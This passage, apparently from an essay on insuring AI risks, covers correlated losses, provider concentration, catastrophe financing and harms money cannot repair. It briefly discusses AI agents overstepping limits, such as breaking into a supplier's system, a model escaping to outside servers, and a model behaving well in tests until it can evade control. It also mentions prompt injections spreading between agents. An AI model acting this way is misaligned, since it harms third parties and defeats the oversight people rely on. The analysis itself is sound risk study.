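| Many policyholders suffer losses together | A faulty update to a model that thousands of companies use | Less dependence on one model, a cap on what the insurer pays for one event, and reinsurance |
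| The loss exceeds the available capital | An AI-assisted attack that shuts down a national payment network | Layers of cover, with the industry and then the government paying above private insurers |
| No payment could repair the harm | A model that helps someone release an engineered virus, or that permanently escapes human control | Legal requirements to prevent it before anyone trains or releases the model |
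| The policyholder intended the act | A company that lies to investors about what its AI can do | Penalties that the company and its managers must pay themselves |

The most familiar of these problems is deliberate wrongdoing by the policyholder, which insurers refuse to cover because doing so would make it cheaper. Leung and colleagues give the example of Delphia and Global Predictions, two firms that faced action from the US securities regulator over false claims about their AI. A company can still insure against deliberate acts by others, such as theft.

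AI agents make it harder to distinguish accidental harm from intended harm. Suppose a company's agent breaks into a supplier's system to finish a task, although nobody told it to. The company did not intend the break-in, so an insurer could reasonably treat it as an accident. That would change if a manager learned of the agent's behaviour and let it continue. Policies should state whose knowledge counts, because the agent's records may contain a deliberate plan that no employee saw.

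### The price of failing together

Take 1,000 firms that each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. An insurer that covers them all should expect $10 million in claims, whether or not the losses are connected. The connection affects how far a bad year can stray from that average. The standard deviation measures this spread, and it depends on the correlation between any two firms' losses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always happen together:

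Standard deviation = $1 million × √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 × (1 + 999 × correlation))

The result is $3.1 million if losses are independent, $31.6 million at a correlation of 0.1, and $99.5 million if all the firms fail together. At a correlation of 0.1, when one firm suffers a loss, the chance that another does too rises from 1% to about 11%.

Insurers need capital to survive bad years. According to Trout and colleagues, regulators typically require enough to cover a loss expected once in 200 years. The table assumes that investors want a 10% annual return on this capital and ignores the insurer's expenses. The middle column also assumes that losses cluster because a shared fault raises each firm's risk to about 32% in one year out of 100. In the other years, the risk is about 0.7%.

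| | Independent | Correlation of 0.1 | All fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Standard deviation | $3.1 million | $31.6 million | $99.5 million |
| Claims in a 1-in-200 year | $19 million | $323 million | $1 billion |
| Capital needed beyond expected claims | $9 million | $313 million | $990 million |
| Annual cost of that capital | $0.9 million | $31.3 million | $99 million |
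| Premium per firm | $10,900 | $41,300 | $109,000 |

Few firms would pay $109,000 to insure an expected loss of $10,000. But an insurer could easily overlook the correlation and charge too little. If it sold the cover in the last column for $14,000, it would have an 82% chance of going 20 years without a claim. Until a bad year cost it $1 billion, it would take customers from competitors that priced the risk correctly.

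Selling more policies would hardly help if firms' losses are correlated. If losses are independent, insuring a million firms instead of 1,000 cuts the standard deviation of total claims from 31% of expected claims to 1%. If the correlation between any two firms' losses is 0.1, it falls only from 316% to 315%.

Hurricanes also hit many policyholders at once, and insurers cover them because a reinsurer can balance a storm in Florida against a quiet year in Japan. Spreading risk across regions helps less when companies in Florida and Japan use the same model. Leung and colleagues add that a hurricane has an outside trigger and a measurable strength, while a fault in a model has no obvious scale of severity.

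### Dependence on a few providers

Correlation between AI losses depends partly on how many companies use the same models. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80% of deployments. More recently, *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) reports that two companies share 70% of the $34 billion that businesses spent on AI coding tools this year. In an August survey reported in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026), 33% of the 162 businesses that named their main platform for AI agents chose OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic.

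Surveys differ on how far ahead the leading provider is. a16z's *Leaders, Gainers and Unexpected Winners in the Enterprise AI Arms Race* puts OpenAI's share of business spending on models at about 56%. An insurer should care more about which provider its own customers use and how much they depend on it than about market share. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) puts business spending on AI at $177 billion, more than four times the previous year's figure, so a fault at one provider could now do much more damage. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic.

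Business use is also moving the other way, toward open-weight models, which companies can download and run themselves. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026), citing data from the software company Databricks, reports that these models rose from 7.3% of business AI traffic in July to 30.9% in November. A company with its own copy can keep working if the developer withdraws the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 for 18 days. But if the downloaded model contains a flaw, every user has to replace it separately.

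Spreading customers across providers reduces the largest loss. If the 1,000 firms in the example split equally among three providers, and each provider had an independent 1% chance of a fault that hit all its users, expected claims would still be $10 million, but the 1-in-200-year loss would fall from $1 billion to about $333 million. Large shared losses would occur about three times as often, but an insurer would need only a third of the capital to survive one.

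Trout and colleagues say most companies that build AI applications keep a backup with another provider. The backup protects them from an outage if the other providers can handle the extra demand when everyone switches at once, but it does not protect them from a month of wrong answers that nobody notices, or recover leaked data.

Some weaknesses would affect every provider. Trout and colleagues list prompt injections that spread from agent to agent, and flaws in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. So far, researchers have only demonstrated such attacks, and none has caused a major loss. A court ruling that made companies liable for more AI errors would also raise claims across the whole market, no matter how varied the models were.

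Insurers currently protect themselves against correlated losses by setting low coverage limits and excluding failures of model providers. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers aggregation, the combined loss when one failure hits many insured clients. Some of those clients might recover part of their losses under policies that don't mention AI, which would leave their insurers with the correlated losses they had tried to avoid.

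### A weakness in shared mathematics

Companies can share a dependency without sharing a supplier. For example, in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies say the public faces no immediate threat, and that the newer American "post-quantum" standards use different mathematics and remain sound. Both plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

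US officials gave mixed signals about the danger. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) described "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information in a notice on 2 December. In a statement the same day, the NSA and two other agencies said they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that researchers expect the attacks to improve. American, British and Australian agencies and eight large technology companies have called for a faster switch to quantum-resistant encryption, according to Kovacs's *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026).

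The companies did not name an algorithm, which is sensible while so many systems remain exposed, but it prevents insurers from counting the customers at risk. Insurers also cannot reduce the risk by choosing customers in different industries or with different cloud providers, because those customers may all use the same mathematics. They can ask when each customer will replace its encryption. *One In Five Companies Look Quantum-Ready From Outside* (Hinton, 2026) reports that about 21% of 330,000 companies had at least one public system that supported post-quantum encryption. Many probably got this support from their cloud provider without planning for it, so the figure is weak evidence about their other systems.

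The timing of a loss is also unclear. Foreign adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages, according to *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026). If someone copies a hospital's encrypted records in 2026 and decrypts them in 2029, the hospital will have bought four annual policies by then, and an insurer that priced only 12 months of risk in 2026 will not want to pay. Switching encryption in 2027 would protect new records but not the stolen copies.

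A month before the announcement, John Buselli, a quantum security specialist at IBM, said he did not expect quantum computers to cause an insurance catastrophe. If one came, he expected it to hit payment networks, and he said nobody had shown him how to price it (*IBM's Quantum Safety Lead Doesn't Expect A Cyber Catastrophe*, Hinton, 2026). Three companies process 97% of the world's credit card transactions, according to a study by the Swiss Re Institute and the London School of Economics (described in *Swiss Re*, Hinton, 2026).

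### Losses larger than the available capital

Even an insurer that priced correlation perfectly could run out of money. The Swiss Re study concludes that extreme cyber losses "by definition" exceed what the private sector can bear, but this definition doesn't specify where the limit lies. Trout and colleagues use $50 billion as a rough threshold above which conventional insurance is almost unavailable. Paying a $50 billion loss would take nearly seven years of premiums from the entire American cyber insurance market at the 2025 level. Covid-19 caused over $10 trillion in direct health losses in the United States alone, which would take more than 1,300 years of those premiums to pay.

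An AI disaster could also shrink insurers' capital just as claims arrived, because insurers invest their reserves. Trout and colleagues report that, since ChatGPT's launch, leading AI companies have produced about three-quarters of the returns of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. A disaster that destroyed confidence in AI could therefore hurt even insurers that had never covered an AI company.

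Leung and colleagues and Trout and colleagues discuss several ways to pay for losses beyond the reach of ordinary insurance:

| Structure | Limit it relaxes | Effect on incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' mutual | The shortage of insurers willing to cover developers | Members have reason to police each other, but they also set the rules |
| Catastrophe bonds | Insurers' limited capital, by adding money from investors | Little loss of care if the policyholder cannot influence the event that triggers payment |
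| Price-Anderson nuclear scheme | The capital of any one operator or insurer | Each operator has a stake in the others' safety, but the government bears the largest losses |
| Terrorism reinsurance after 2001 | Insurers' fear of losses they cannot survive | Less reason to price and prevent attacks, because the government subsidises the cover |
| Government as last-resort insurer | The limits of private capital | The greatest moral hazard, unless companies keep part of the loss and meet safety conditions |

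The model for a developers' mutual is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which is owned by reactor operators and also works with ordinary insurers and reinsurers. Trout and colleagues expect a mutual to pay for safety research that no single developer would fund, since every member would share the benefit. But after a disaster at one developer, investors could abandon all of them, leaving members short of money just as the mutual was asking for extra contributions.

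With a catastrophe bond, investors put up money in advance and earn high interest. If a specified event happens, they lose some or all of their money and the insurer uses it to pay claims. The investors cannot go bankrupt before paying, but tying up the full amount makes the cover expensive, and these bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover. The main difficulty for AI is choosing the event that triggers payment. A $200 million bond might pay if a major provider is offline for 24 hours. If the provider's model stayed online but gave harmful answers for a month, the insurers would face the claims and the bond would pay nothing. A bond triggered by the withdrawal of a model would cover that case, but a provider that had sponsored the bond would then have a financial reason to withdraw its model.

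### Two American precedents

The Price-Anderson Act divides the cost of a nuclear accident into three tiers. Ordinary insurers cover about $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion, and the government is the final backstop. Trout and colleagues say the scheme gave insurers the confidence to enter the market and has earned the government modest net revenue. Operators share the second tier, so one careless operator puts all the others at financial risk.

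The scheme would be harder to run with a few AI developers than with dozens of reactors. If five developers shared a $13 billion tier equally, each would owe $2.6 billion after one accident, which some could not pay. The two private tiers would cover only $13.5 billion of a $100 billion disaster, leaving the government with more than 86% of the cost. Developers would have good reason to prevent accidents that the private tiers could cover, but much less financial reason to limit losses beyond $13.5 billion.

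Terrorism cover shows what can happen when insurers discover a risk they have not priced. According to Trout and colleagues, the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $56 billion in lives and property in today's money, out of a total economic cost of about $150 billion. Insurers then excluded terrorism from many policies. Airlines and builders could no longer meet the insurance conditions of their loans, so planes stayed on the ground and construction projects stopped. Trout and colleagues blame consumer fear for most of the wider cost and think the loss of insurance made it worse.

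The federal government responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which pays part of the largest losses. Insurers returned because they knew how much they could lose. But Trout and colleagues call the programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it created moral hazard. Price-Anderson is the better model for AI because the industry pays a large share before taxpayers do.

A government will probably pay after an AI catastrophe even if it has promised nothing. Companies that expect a rescue take more risk, which Trout calls "charity hazard". An agreement made in advance could reduce this hazard by requiring developers to pay premiums, accept security rules and bear the first part of any loss. The government could also give insurers summary results from its classified tests of models, which no private laboratory could supply.

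Leung and colleagues expect companies to begin by using several providers, and then to form mutuals or similar groups. They expect government support to come last, after insurers have recorded enough incidents to define what it should cover. This forecast is plausible because legislatures seldom act before a disaster. Following it as a plan would have a serious weakness, because a government that waits until after a catastrophe has to pay when it can no longer demand precautions in return.

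### Harm that money cannot repair

Insurance often covers losses that money cannot replace. Life insurance, for example, supports the family of someone who has died. This works because someone survives to receive the money, someone else has the money to pay, and courts and banks can carry out the transfer.

A mutual compensates the victims of one developer's failure with money from developers that have not failed, a bond uses money from investors, and a government uses money from taxpayers. Human extinction would leave no one to pay or be compensated, so combining these structures or making them larger would not help. An insurer could sell extinction cover at any price, knowing it would never pay a claim, so the premium would not be evidence of how large the risk is.

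Insurance could not compensate for a permanent loss of human control over AI systems, even if many people survived. Insurance contracts depend on institutions that can enforce them, and those institutions might no longer be under human control either. Insurers could pay for some of the damage along the way, such as destroyed equipment, but no payment could restore people's ability to make their own decisions, which is the most important loss.

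Supporters of insurance can reply that insurers don't need to cover extinction to help prevent it. They could cover its precursors, smaller failures with the same causes. One candidate is Trout's example of a model that escapes to outside servers during testing. The insurer would want to know how the developer isolates its models, and its inspectors might find a weakness that could also lead to a far worse failure.

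The reply is partly right, but the insurer's financial interest would be much too small. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of an escape that costs the insurer $2 billion, and one escape in 100 grows into a catastrophe that costs society another $10 trillion. A safeguard that halves the chance of an escape saves the insurer an expected $10 million a year. It saves society as a whole, including the insurer, an expected $510 million a year, so the insurer has reason to spend only about 2% of what the safeguard is worth. If the catastrophe were extinction, the share would be even smaller.

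Courts could try to close this gap with the punitive damages Weil proposes, which would make the developer pay after an escape for the catastrophe it risked. In this example, the fair charge for a 1% chance of a $10 trillion loss would be $100 billion. That is five times the most that Trout thinks insurers could cover for one company, so it would again exceed the capital limit.

Insurers can also respond only to precursors that occur and that somebody notices. A developer might have several small escapes before a serious one, which would give an insurer time to raise its price or refuse cover. But a terrorist who used a model to design a virus might succeed at the first attempt, so insurers would have no earlier claim to learn from. A model might also behave well in every test until it had the access it needed to evade control. For dangers like these, regulators would need the power to stop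 a developer from training or releasing a model. An insurer's inspections could supply some of the evidence for that decision, but its willingness to cover smaller failures would not show that the model was safe to release.
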